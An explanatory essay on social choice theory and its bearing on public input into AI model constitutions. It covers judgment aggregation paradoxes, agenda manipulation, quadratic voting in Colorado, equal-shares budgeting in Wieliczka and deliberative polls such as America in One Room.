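Each group is consistent, but two thirds of the voters accept the rule, two thirds accept that it covers this question, and two thirds don't want the model to answer. This kind of contradiction between majorities is called the *discursive dilemma*. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces interest in it to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who described a court of three judges. Two of the judges find that a contract forbade an action, and two find that the defendant did it. Only one judge accepts both findings, so the court also finds, by two votes to one, that the defendant isn't liable. The problem can arise whenever the ballot includes three or more statements that can't all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. For example, the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than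 A" meet this condition, and when a majority accepts each of them, the result is a Condorcet cycle.

A *model constitution*, a written statement of how an AI model should behave that its developer uses in training, contains many connected statements of this kind. If the public votes on it clause by clause, a different majority may pass each clause, and few people may support all the clauses together. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example in which nobody does. Three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker denies a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Every claim therefore has a majority, but all three workers oppose giving up the pay rise. A vote on the clauses of a constitution could likewise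 commit a model to conduct that every voter rejects.

Spreading the votes over time doesn't prevent contradictions. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes bear on the answer, whatever its members now think. A constitution that the public amended every year would build up commitments in the same way. If its clauses conflicted, the developer would have to decide which majority to ignore.

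### The List-Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge a set of statements that includes two independent ones and a third that combines them, such as "both are true". It sets four conditions on the rule for combining the members' judgements.

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of individual judgements, provided that each person is consistent and takes a position on every statement.
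- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgements are also consistent and complete.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on what individuals think of that statement, and the same standard applies to every statement.
- *Anonymity*: everyone's judgements count equally.

No rule meets all four. The theorem resembles Arrow's, with statements in place of rankings, and the court example shows why it holds. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court's decision on a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it, and statements with equal support must be treated alike. Two judges accept that the contract forbade the action, two that the defendant did it, and two that he isn't liable. The court must therefore accept all three statements, which contradict one another, or reject all three and hold that the contract allowed the action, that the defendant didn't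 do it, and that he is liable anyway.

The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges. We can add the extra judges in pairs, where one judge accepts both grounds and thinks the defendant is liable, and the other denies both and thinks he isn't. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the statements still have equal support. With an even number of judges, half may accept a statement while half accept its opposite, and the court must then accept both or neither.

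Like Arrow's theorem, this one has an exception for people who can be lined up by their views. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority judgements are consistent if people can be put in a line so that, for every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every statement. The three groups in the AI example can't form such a line. If those who accept everything stand in the middle, each of the first two statements splits the line into supporters on one side and opponents on the other, but "answer it" has opponents on both sides of its supporters. Compromise options in the Commons also had opponents on both sides.

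### Choosing which majority to overrule

Requiring more than a simple majority can prevent contradictions by leaving some questions undecided. But a model has to do something when a user asks it a question, and a group that wants a complete and consistent set of answers must sometimes overrule a majority.

One way is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. In the AI example, the model then answers the question. This method gives the public a set of reasons that fit together and extend to new cases, which is what a constitution is for. But it can also impose a conclusion that everybody opposes, as in the workers' case. The result depends on which statements the organiser lists as premises, and the method gives people a reason to misreport their views. For example, the voters who accept the rule but think the question is unlawful may care most about stopping the answer. If they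 vote against the rule, it fails and the model is no longer bound to answer.

Voting only on conclusions avoids that problem, and the model refuses. But a vote on conclusions doesn't record reasons, so it offers little guidance on the next question. Users ask a model far more questions than any public could vote on, so somebody has to choose which cases to put to a vote and work out a general rule from the results. Different samples of cases may lead to different rules.

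The group could instead vote on the statements in a fixed order, letting earlier decisions settle later ones where possible. With three statements, the majority loses on whichever comes last.

| Last statement in the order | Result forced by the first two votes |
|---|---|
| "Answer it" | The model answers, although two thirds object |
| "This question is lawful" | The question counts as unlawful, although two thirds think it lawful |
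| "Answer every lawful question" | The rule falls, although two thirds support it |

Whoever writes the timetable can therefore choose among three outcomes without changing any votes. The middle outcome is absurd because the order of a ballot can't change what the law says. A group could avoid that outcome by leaving legal and factual questions to a court or a panel of experts, but someone would then have to decide which questions are factual.

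### McKelvey's theorem

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how much the order of votes can affect the outcome when options differ in more than one respect. He assumed that each voter has a favourite point in a space of two or more dimensions and prefers options closer to it. A series of majority votes can then lead from any option to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it. The exception is when the voters' favourites balance around a central point, so that no straight line through it leaves more than half of the voters on one side.

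Suppose the town board sets its budgets for parks and roads, each between 0 and 100 thousand dollars. Voter 1 wants 30 for parks and 30 for roads, Voter 2 wants 70 and 30, and Voter 3 wants 30 and 70. The current budget is 40 for each. A clerk who wants to spend as much as possible puts four proposals to a vote in turn, each against the winner of the previous vote. The table gives each budget's distance from what each voter wants.

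| Budget (parks, roads) | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 (current) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | – |
| 59, 59 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 2 and 3 |
| 59, 2 | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | 1 and 2 |
| 2, 2 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 1 and 3 |
| 97, 97 | 94.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 2 and 3 |

Four honest majority votes take the board to a budget that all three members like much less than the one they started with. They would vote unanimously to go back, so the clerk also needs the power to end the voting.

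The scheme works only if the members consider one vote at a time. If they knew all four proposals in advance and looked ahead, they would reject the first. Voter 3 slightly prefers 59 and 59 to the current budget, but he would see that the next vote would then leave almost nothing for roads. He and Voter 1 would vote to keep the current budget. Publishing the whole agenda before the first vote therefore gives some protection, at least when the agenda is short enough for people to work through.

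Experiments suggest that agenda control has a real but limited effect. In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft. They designed the sequence of votes to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it. They then ran experiments with committees in a laboratory and concluded that an agenda can influence decisions in some circumstances. Morris Fiorina and Plott (1978) had five-person committees choose a point on a two-dimensional map, with members free to make proposals. Even when no point could beat all the others, the committees' choices clustered near the middle instead of scattering as McKelvey's theorem might suggest. The risk of manipulation seems greatest when one person controls the proposals.

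Legislatures don't wander from one extreme to another either. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a single left-right scale accounts for most recorded votes in the US Congress. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that legislatures owe much of their stability to their own rules, because committees hold back some proposals and limits on amendments exclude others. It is hard to say how often this agenda control changes a decision, because voting records can't show how legislators would have chosen between options that were never put to a vote against each other. In 2019, for example, MPs never voted directly between the customs union and May's deal.

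The Speaker of the House also controlled the agenda in the Brexit votes. MPs submitted eight motions for the second round, and he selected four, excluding one for leaving without a deal. Aidt and colleagues had proposed putting every option with a minimum level of support on the ballot, then having MPs eliminate the least popular option in each round until two remained. This would have taken the selection away from the Speaker, though someone would still have had to set the minimum and decide when two similar motions counted as one.

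## Counting intensity and protecting minorities in Colorado and Wieliczka

A majority that cares only slightly about an issue can outvote a minority that cares a great deal, as in the earlier example of the park and the clinic. If the same people make up the majority on every issue, the minority loses every time. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, argue that the usual protections, such as supermajority requirements and rights that judges enforce, cause problems including gridlock and corruption. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried letting voters show how strongly they felt. The Polish town of Wieliczka instead gave every voter control of an equal share of the money.

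### Quadratic voting in Colorado

In spring 2019, more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for about $40 million of Colorado's budget. The year before, according to The Colorado Sun (2019), each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 different bills, and many bills received roughly the same support. Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, wanted to know which bills his colleagues cared about most.

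He used a version of *quadratic voting*, in which n votes for an option cost n² credits. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that the 41 members each had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. One vote for a bill cost 1 token and two votes cost 4, so a member could spend all 100 tokens on ten votes for one bill or on five votes for each of four bills.

Nobody spent everything on a single bill. An equal-pay bill won with 60 votes, according to a Wired report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019). That is about one and a half votes per member. Party leaders still decided the final list, and they funded some low-ranked bills. Hansen said that many bills would have received money under any procedure, but that the vote gave a clearer signal. Senate Democrats instead ranked their favourite bills, and the senator who led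 that exercise thought it had reached a similar outcome more simply.

The cost is squared so that each extra vote for an option costs two credits more than the last, starting with 1, 3, 5 and 7. A voter should keep buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. That worth is pv, where v is the value she places on winning and p is the chance that one more vote changes the result. The cost of n votes rises at a rate of about 2n, so she stops when 2n = pv. If p is the same for everyone, a voter who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, and the side with the greater total value wins. If the cost rose with the cube of n instead, she would have to care nine times as much to buy three times as many votes.

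However, p isn't the same for everyone. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that the assumption fails when voters respond to one another's strategies, although in its model the result still approaches the efficient one as the electorate grows. In Colorado's vote, proposals to legalise sports betting and to end taxpayer refunds were among the most important of the session but received few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had saved their tokens because they expected the party to fund these proposals anyway. A low score could therefore mean either that members didn't care about a bill or that they thought it was safe.

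Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, tested whether the rule's minority victories are worth having. They asked 313 Californians, recruited online, to divide 100 points among four ballot proposals by importance, then vote under a simplified quadratic rule. All four results matched those of a majority vote. The researchers then simulated 10,000 electorates by drawing at random from these respondents, under several assumptions about how people would vote. On average, a minority won at least one proposal in 30% of the simulations. Quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible gain over deciding at random, against 95% for majority rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In 31% of the simulations with a minority victory, the voters as a whole did worse than under majority rule. After the researchers adjusted the sample to match opinion on immigration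 among all their respondents, quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible gain and majority rule 91%, and the share of minority-victory simulations in which voters did worse fell to 17%.

Colorado kept using the method for several years. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, an account by the foundation that promotes the method, describes votes in state agencies in 2020 and among Democrats in both chambers from 2021 to 2023. Senate Republicans joined in 2022. The legislators' ballots were secret, and a conservative group sued. Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024) found that the secrecy broke the state's open meetings law, because citizens couldn't learn how their representatives had set priorities. The judge considered quadratic voting itself lawful and useful if the votes were public.

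The Democrats switched to a survey that published each member's choices. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) describes members picking a limited number of top bills in each of three categories, which shows much less about how strongly they support each bill. On the test of effect, the rankings influence decisions but don't bind anyone. High-ranking bills usually pass more often, but in 2023 a bill for an "In God We Trust" licence plate became law after ranking at the bottom.

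### Collusion, false identities and money

Publishing the ballots also makes it easier to trade votes, because each side can check that the other kept its promise. Suppose two members care about different bills, and each can cast ten votes for their own bill. If each instead spends 50 tokens on each bill, and the rule allows fractions of a vote, both bills get about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives this gain of a factor of √2. Four members with four different favourites can double the votes for each bill, because each member can give five votes to all four.

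*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats collusion as the method's most worrying weakness. It also proves that a voter can sometimes gain by rating another option above her true favourite. The paper shows that the method meets a version of Arrow's independence condition, in which a new option arrives and voters change only their votes for that option. But someone who has already spent all her credits can't vote for the new option without taking votes away from another.

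False identities allow one person to collude with herself. By posing as four voters and dividing 100 tokens among them, she can cast 20 votes for one bill instead of ten. Colorado's legislators couldn't do this, because the organisers knew who they were. The problem is much worse in blockchain organisations, whose members vote with digital tokens and can open any number of accounts. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, recalculated 50 real votes in five such organisations as if they had used quadratic voting. They found that an attacker could have multiplied her voting power by between 1,172 and 4,039 by splitting her tokens among accounts in the best way. At Uniswap, one of the five, about $75,000 would have been enough to win a vote worth $300 million.

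Charging a fee for each account doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the fee is one token. Someone with 100 tokens does best to open 50 accounts and keep one token in each after paying the fees, which gives her 50 votes instead of ten. Someone with 10,000 tokens can get 5,000 votes the same way, so a hundred times the wealth still buys a hundred times the votes. Bennett and colleagues prove that a higher fee lowers the number of votes each token buys but leaves voting power proportional to wealth. A public vote on an AI company's rules would have the same weakness if people could register more than once.

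The original proposal had voters pay in real money, with the proceeds shared among the other voters. This favours rich people because they mind losing a dollar less. If a rich voter minds only a tenth as much as a poor one, he will buy ten times as many votes for the same strength of feeling. Giving everyone equal credits removes this advantage but loses information about how much each voter cares overall. A member who cares about two bills in the ratio of four to three will give them eight votes and six, and so will a colleague who cares ten times as much about both.

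### Equal shares in Wieliczka

*Participatory budgeting* lets residents propose projects and vote on which ones their local government should fund. In *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages*, MacRae (2025) calls Poland a global leader in the practice and describes a park in central Kraków that residents created this way. Most cities use a *greedy* count, which funds projects in order of votes received until the money runs out. This can violate *proportionality*, the requirement that a group making up a given share of voters controls about that share of the outcome.

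Suppose 100 people have 100,000 złoty to spend. Sixty live in the north of the town and approve five northern projects, while 40 live in the south and approve five southern ones. Each project costs 20,000. The greedy count funds all five northern projects and nothing in the south.

The *method of equal shares* gives every voter an imaginary account with an equal part of the budget, here 1,000 złoty. At each step it funds the most popular project whose supporters can still afford it, and they split the cost.

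| Project funded | Each supporter pays | Left per northern voter | Left per southern voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern project 1 | 333 | 667 | 1,000 |
| Northern project 2 | 333 | 333 | 1,000 |
| Northern project 3 | 333 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Southern project 1 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Southern project 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The north gets three projects and the south two, matching their shares of the voters. In real elections people's approvals overlap, so supporters of the same project may have different amounts left. Those who can't pay a full share contribute what they have, and the others cover the rest. When the method compares projects, it counts a supporter who pays half as much as the others as half a vote.

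Wieliczka was the first town to use the method, according to AGH University's *How to please voters*. In April 2023, 6,586 residents voted on how to spend one million złoty on environmental projects. An equal split gave each voter about 151 złoty, but much of this imaginary money belonged to voters whose projects could not win, so the organisers raised everyone's account in small steps until another increase would have overspent the real budget. Each account reached 313 złoty, and 30 of the 64 projects won, costing 995,079 złoty in total.

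In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, Flis, Faliszewski, Peters and colleagues (2023) compared this with what the greedy count would have chosen from the same ballots.

| | Equal shares | Greedy count |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got none of the projects they approved | 18% | 28% |
| Approved projects funded per voter, on average | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Greatest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

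The greedy count would also have left the southern part of the municipality without a project. Flis and colleagues helped develop the method, so they aren't neutral judges, but anyone with the ballots could repeat these calculations. The comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way under either rule. About half of the voters approved only one project, which limited what any rule could do for them.

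Equal shares can be hard to explain to the losers. An educational trail costing 100,000 złoty failed because its supporters had only 93,900 left after many of them had helped pay for a more popular project. The method therefore gives people a reason to leave a sure winner off their ballots. In the example above, suppose all 100 voters also liked a plan for a central park costing 20,000 złoty. If they all approved it, each would pay 200 złoty. If ten left it off their ballots, the other 90 would pay about 222 złoty each and it would still win. The ten would keep their 200 złoty for other projects and could still use the park.

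Świecie, another Polish town, and Aarau in Switzerland adopted the method later in 2023. It suits decisions that fund many separate projects, but a city can't build 60% of a bridge for one group and 40% of a tunnel for another. A single constraint on an AI system is similarly hard to divide, although a long document might give different groups some of the clauses they want. (A later section describes a way of choosing proportional sets of written statements.)

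### Comparing one person's gain with another's

When a group makes one decision for everybody, it would help to know which side has more at stake. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to combine these stakes, expressed as *utilities*, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes a person likes more. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles are consistent, and that society's are too, so that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two options, society is too. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

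The last assumption means that society's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. A fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes gives each person the average of the two utilities, and it does the same for society. So whatever formula turns individual utilities into society's must preserve averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this formula out, because the formula uses more than rankings. (A later section covers how much welfare a rule can lose when it has only rankings to work with.)

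But the theorem doesn't give the weights. Suppose Ann's utility is 1 for a clinic and 0 for a park, and Ben's is the reverse. With equal weights, the two options tie. If we multiply Ann's utilities by three, the clinic wins, but the new numbers describe the same choices by Ann, including those between gambles. To decide which numbers to use, we have to compare what the clinic means to Ann with what the park means to Ben, and no ballot supplies that comparison. Even Casella and Sanchez's measure of welfare depends on an assumption about it, since they gave everyone the same 100 points.

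The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that rough comparisons of people's gains and losses are often enough. His example was the emperor Nero, who supposedly played music while Rome burned. We don't need an exact measure of anyone's happiness to say that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained. Sen proposed considering a range of plausible weights and ranking one option above another only if it does better under all of them. Suppose 49 people need a clinic and 51 want a park, and we think each of the 49 has between two and ten times as much at stake as each of the 51. The clinic wins throughout that range. If we think the range runs from half as much to ten times as much, the method doesn't rank either option above the other.

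Sceptics, most famously the economist Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, held that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so such comparisons are value judgements. They can reply to Sen that somebody has to choose the range, and that people who disagree about a policy will often disagree about the range too. This seems right for many political disputes. But a group that has to decide can't avoid the problem by counting each person once, because the total is then the same as if everyone had equal amounts at stake. The group can still defend equal votes, or equal tokens and budget shares, as a fair way to divide power without claiming that these measure anyone's wellbeing.

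## America in One Room and the deliberative poll

Elections, quadratic voting and participatory budgeting record the opinions people already have. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a random sample of the public, let its members study and discuss the issues for a few days, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

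The best-known example is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. Over one long weekend, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live and work legally in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%.

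### How the method works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps they followed in Dallas.

1. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants from a panel designed to represent the country. It also recruited a control group of 844 people.
2. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The participants did this before they saw any material.
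3. The participants received printed briefings and short videos with arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked the material.
4. The organisers assigned participants at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. A trained moderator took each group through the arguments without revealing a view.
5. The groups agreed on questions and put them to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
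6. On the last day, the participants rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. The control group did the same at about the same time, without briefings or discussions.

If some event in the news had changed everybody's mind that month, the control group's ratings would have moved too. They hardly did.

Citizens' assemblies end with joint recommendations, but participants in a deliberative poll make no joint decision, not even by a show of hands. Fishkin avoids one because people who have to agree on a text or declare their position in front of others come under pressure to go along with the group. Any consensus they do reach will appear in their questionnaire answers.

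Participants can only rate the organisers' proposals, not amend them or draft a compromise. Nobody has to reconcile the ratings, so the majority's views can contradict each other even when each participant's views are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

### What changed in Dallas

Fishkin's team concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats the other. Most members of each party who took a position were also on the same side of the scale as their party's extreme group. The table gives average ratings for six of the 26.

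| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Fund a bond for every newborn | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
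| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

The changes didn't all favour one party. Republicans moved left on immigration, while Democrats became less enthusiastic about several expensive programmes, partly because of concern about the national debt. Some also came to doubt that a single minimum wage could suit every part of the country. Support for the trade agreement among Republicans rose from 23% before the weekend to 62% after it.

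The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. After comparing the results with the control group, the researchers count 20 as statistically significant cases of depolarisation, including the trade agreement, where the gap narrowed only a little but both parties ended up in favour. The gap widened slightly on the Green New Deal. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less, so discussion didn't simply make everyone more alike.

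*Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, published later in Persuasion, makes the stronger claim that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarisation. The researchers' 2021 results support this only for people who had started at 0 or 10, the ends of the scale. These people could move only towards the middle, and some would probably have done so without any discussion. However, the effect on all 26 proposals remains after comparison with the control group, which should have drifted in the same way.

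Feelings towards the other party also improved. On a scale where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed.

The Dallas event was more representative than most public consultations, but it included only registered voters. Undocumented immigrants therefore took no part in discussing whether to send them home, although many participants talked about their own undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

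### What lasted

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 over the weekend and had fallen to 4.34 by July. Compared with the control group, the lasting effect on policy views seems to have been close to zero. The participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

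Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for a public consultation, whose purpose is to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a government is about to make a decision and wants informed advice, but less reassuring for rules that are meant to last, such as an AI model's constitution. If the participants themselves drift back to their earlier views within a year, people who never heard the arguments have even less reason to accept the conclusions.

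More surprisingly, the participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 59.5% to 31.3% in October 2020, a lead of 28.2 points. Biden's lead in the control group was only 3.8 points. If the difference is taken at face value, a weekend of discussion had changed the margin by about 24 points a year later.

But the two groups had differed from the start. The participants were better educated, less likely to be white or to own a home, and already somewhat more liberal. They included about three percentage points more Democrats and five points fewer Republicans. If everyone had voted for their own party, this difference alone would have added about eight points to Biden's lead.

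To allow for such differences, the researchers used the control group to work out how people's party, education, earlier opinions and other characteristics predicted their votes, then used that formula to predict the participants' votes. The formula worked well for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those whose scores had been between 3 and 5 before the event. The researchers think the weekend got these people interested in politics. In the months after the event, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, learned more about politics, and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing.

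The researchers also estimated that the changes of opinion in Dallas raised the probability of voting for Biden by about two percentage points in the sample as a whole, and by five or six among people in the middle range. The weekend may have affected votes in other ways too, but the 24-point difference almost certainly exaggerates its effect. The researchers write in Persuasion that a 2021 poll on climate and energy had a similar effect on voting in the midterm elections a year later.

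### Disagreeing along the same line

Discussion could also make majority decisions more coherent. Black showed that a Condorcet cycle can't occur if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, even if people disagree about which point on the line is best. For example, people discussing energy may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between. If they all come to see the choice as a tradeoff between cost and cleanliness, those who want wind will rank gas second and coal last, and those who want coal will rank gas second and wind last.

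List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this idea on 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. For each issue they found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and recorded the share of people it fitted. With three options and no ties, that share can't fall below two thirds. The town board in the first section, with its library, park and clinic, scores exactly two thirds.

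Across the 13 issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The increase depended on how much attention the issue had already received.

| Issues | Average share before discussion | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Seven little-discussed issues, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity | 49% | +14 points |
| Three in between, on the broader goals of those utilities | 31% | +12 points |
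| Three prominent issues: the British monarchy, an Australian republic and New Haven's airport | 75% | −1 point |

The average starting shares aren't directly comparable, because the prominent issues had only three options each and the others had four or five. But adjusting for this leaves the pattern of changes much the same.

After discussion, participants' agreement on their first choices had increased on only four of the 13 issues, and the Condorcet winner had changed on eight of the 13. People therefore changed their minds and still often disagreed, but more of them disagreed along the same dimension.

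Learning seems to be part of the explanation. Among participants who answered more factual questions correctly at the end, the share fitting a common line rose by 15 points, compared with 5 points for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people who learn a lot may also differ in other ways. Better evidence comes from New Haven, where half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half began with whether towns should share tax revenue. Comparing the two halves suggested that most of the increase came from the discussions at the event rather than anything people had read or heard beforehand.

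The measure has no known sampling distribution, so the researchers could only roughly estimate which changes were larger than chance would produce. Even after discussion, on the average little-discussed issue, more than a third of participants didn't fit the best line. Deliberation had no average effect on the prominent issues, where a government would probably most want help. Condorcet cycles are rare in large elections anyway, so the main benefit of deliberation may be that people understand what they disagree about.

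### Sunstein's groups and Fishkin's groups

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes people more extreme. In 2005, he and two colleagues, David Schkade and Reid Hastie, had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

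Sunstein gives two causes for this *group polarisation*. When people who lean the same way talk, they mostly hear arguments for their side, including some new to them. They also compare themselves with one another, and those who want the group's approval move further in the direction it already favours.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for these effects in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants. They measured how the opinions of each small group changed on each issue, which gave them 2,601 cases. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

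- *Homogenisation*, in which opinions within a group become more alike, occurred in 59.5% of cases. It was weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spread of opinion (the standard deviation) shrank by an average of 0.013. In a typical group of 20, that is less than the effect of two people each moving a tenth of the scale towards the average.
- *Polarisation*, in which a group moves towards the extreme it was already closer to, occurred in 45.4% of cases. On average, groups moved slightly towards the middle.
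- *Domination*, in which a group moves towards the initial views of its male, richer or better-educated members, occurred in between 44.7% and 48.5% of cases, depending on which advantage the researchers considered.

These figures are small even though the average participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, because the movements didn't consistently favour the extremes or the better-off.

The test for domination measures only changes of opinion. A group in which two confident men did all the talking would pass if they persuaded nobody, though the other members might feel they had taken no real part. Fishkin co-authored this study, the Dallas papers and the work on single-peakedness, so the case for his method would be stronger if researchers with no stake in it had found the same thing.

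The two sets of results are compatible because the groups worked under different conditions. Sunstein's Colorado groups were mostly like-minded, whereas Fishkin assigns a national sample to groups at random, so most groups contain people from both sides. The Colorado groups also had no balanced panels of experts to supply the arguments they were missing. They tried to agree on a joint answer, while participants in a deliberative poll never have to reveal their final opinion. Luskin and colleagues think each of these features matters, but they acknowledge that few studies have tested them separately, so nobody knows which ones an organiser could safely drop to save money.

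Sunstein's first cause may also help explain what happened in Dallas. If people move towards arguments that are new to them, partisans who hear the other side's case should move towards it, and most did. But this means whoever selects the arguments can influence the result.

### Who writes the briefing

The organisers of a deliberative poll decide which proposals to include, what counts as a good argument on each side, and who sits on the expert panels. These choices can affect the outcome even when they are made honestly. Listing two arguments for and two against suggests that the case is evenly balanced, even when most of the evidence is on one side. If the arguments are instead listed in proportion to the evidence, someone has to judge the evidence first, and people on the weaker side will probably object.

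The Dallas event had stronger safeguards than most consultations. People with opposing views checked the briefings, and small groups could send additional questions to neutral fact-checkers. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But participants can notice a pushy moderator more easily than an argument missing from the briefings.

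Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who received information without discussing it changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that the briefing booklet isn't very persuasive by itself. But a slant in it could still reach every group at once, however many people take part, because the moderators use the booklet to guide the discussion.

Organisers could test how much the briefings influence participants by asking two rival teams to write them, giving each version to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and comparing the halves' conclusions. If the conclusions were similar, a sponsor's critics would have much less reason to distrust the result. Any difference would show how much the "considered" opinion depended on who wrote the briefing.

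### Online forums and the companies that sponsor them

A weekend like the one in Dallas requires flights, hotel rooms and a moderator for every group. Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform replaces these with video calls and an automated moderator. The software manages the queue of speakers, limits speaking time, prompts quiet members to contribute and moves the group through the agenda. By 2024 researchers had used it with up to 1,000 people at a time in 104 small groups, and in principle it could handle any number.

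This makes Dahl's arithmetic about speaking time much less of an obstacle. The organisers count questionnaires, so nobody has to merge the groups' conclusions into a single text. The results can still contradict one another, and surveying more people would measure the contradictions more precisely but not remove them.

AI companies have taken an interest in the method. Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a series of online forums. The first, in December 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people in 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual-reality spaces. Later forums were about AI chatbots, beginning in October 2023 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Other companies have since joined the programme, which has included a forum on *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

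It is much harder to say what the companies did with the answers. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) describes the Meta programme, which he worked on, as one of the most ambitious of its kind by a private company. But he doesn't name a rule or product that Meta changed because of the forums on virtual reality or chatbots, or that any company changed because of the forum on agents. The forums' effect on company decisions therefore remains unproven. A company could settle the matter by announcing before a forum which decisions were open and publishing afterwards what it had decided and why.

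A sponsor also chooses the questions. A company could ask people in 32 countries how prominently it should label a chatbot and never ask whether children should have access to it. The answers might be thoughtful and representative without addressing the most important decision.

Governments don't always adopt what participants considered. In California, reformers used a deliberative poll to develop proposals for changing how the state is governed. *Deliberative Agenda Setting*, by Fishkin, Kousser and colleagues, reports that one proposal passed the legislature, but a ballot measure, Proposition 31, failed. It argues that the ideas participants had discussed might have passed if the measure hadn't also included others that they had never considered and that attracted opposition. For a poll to have its intended effect, the text put to a vote has to match what participants discussed.

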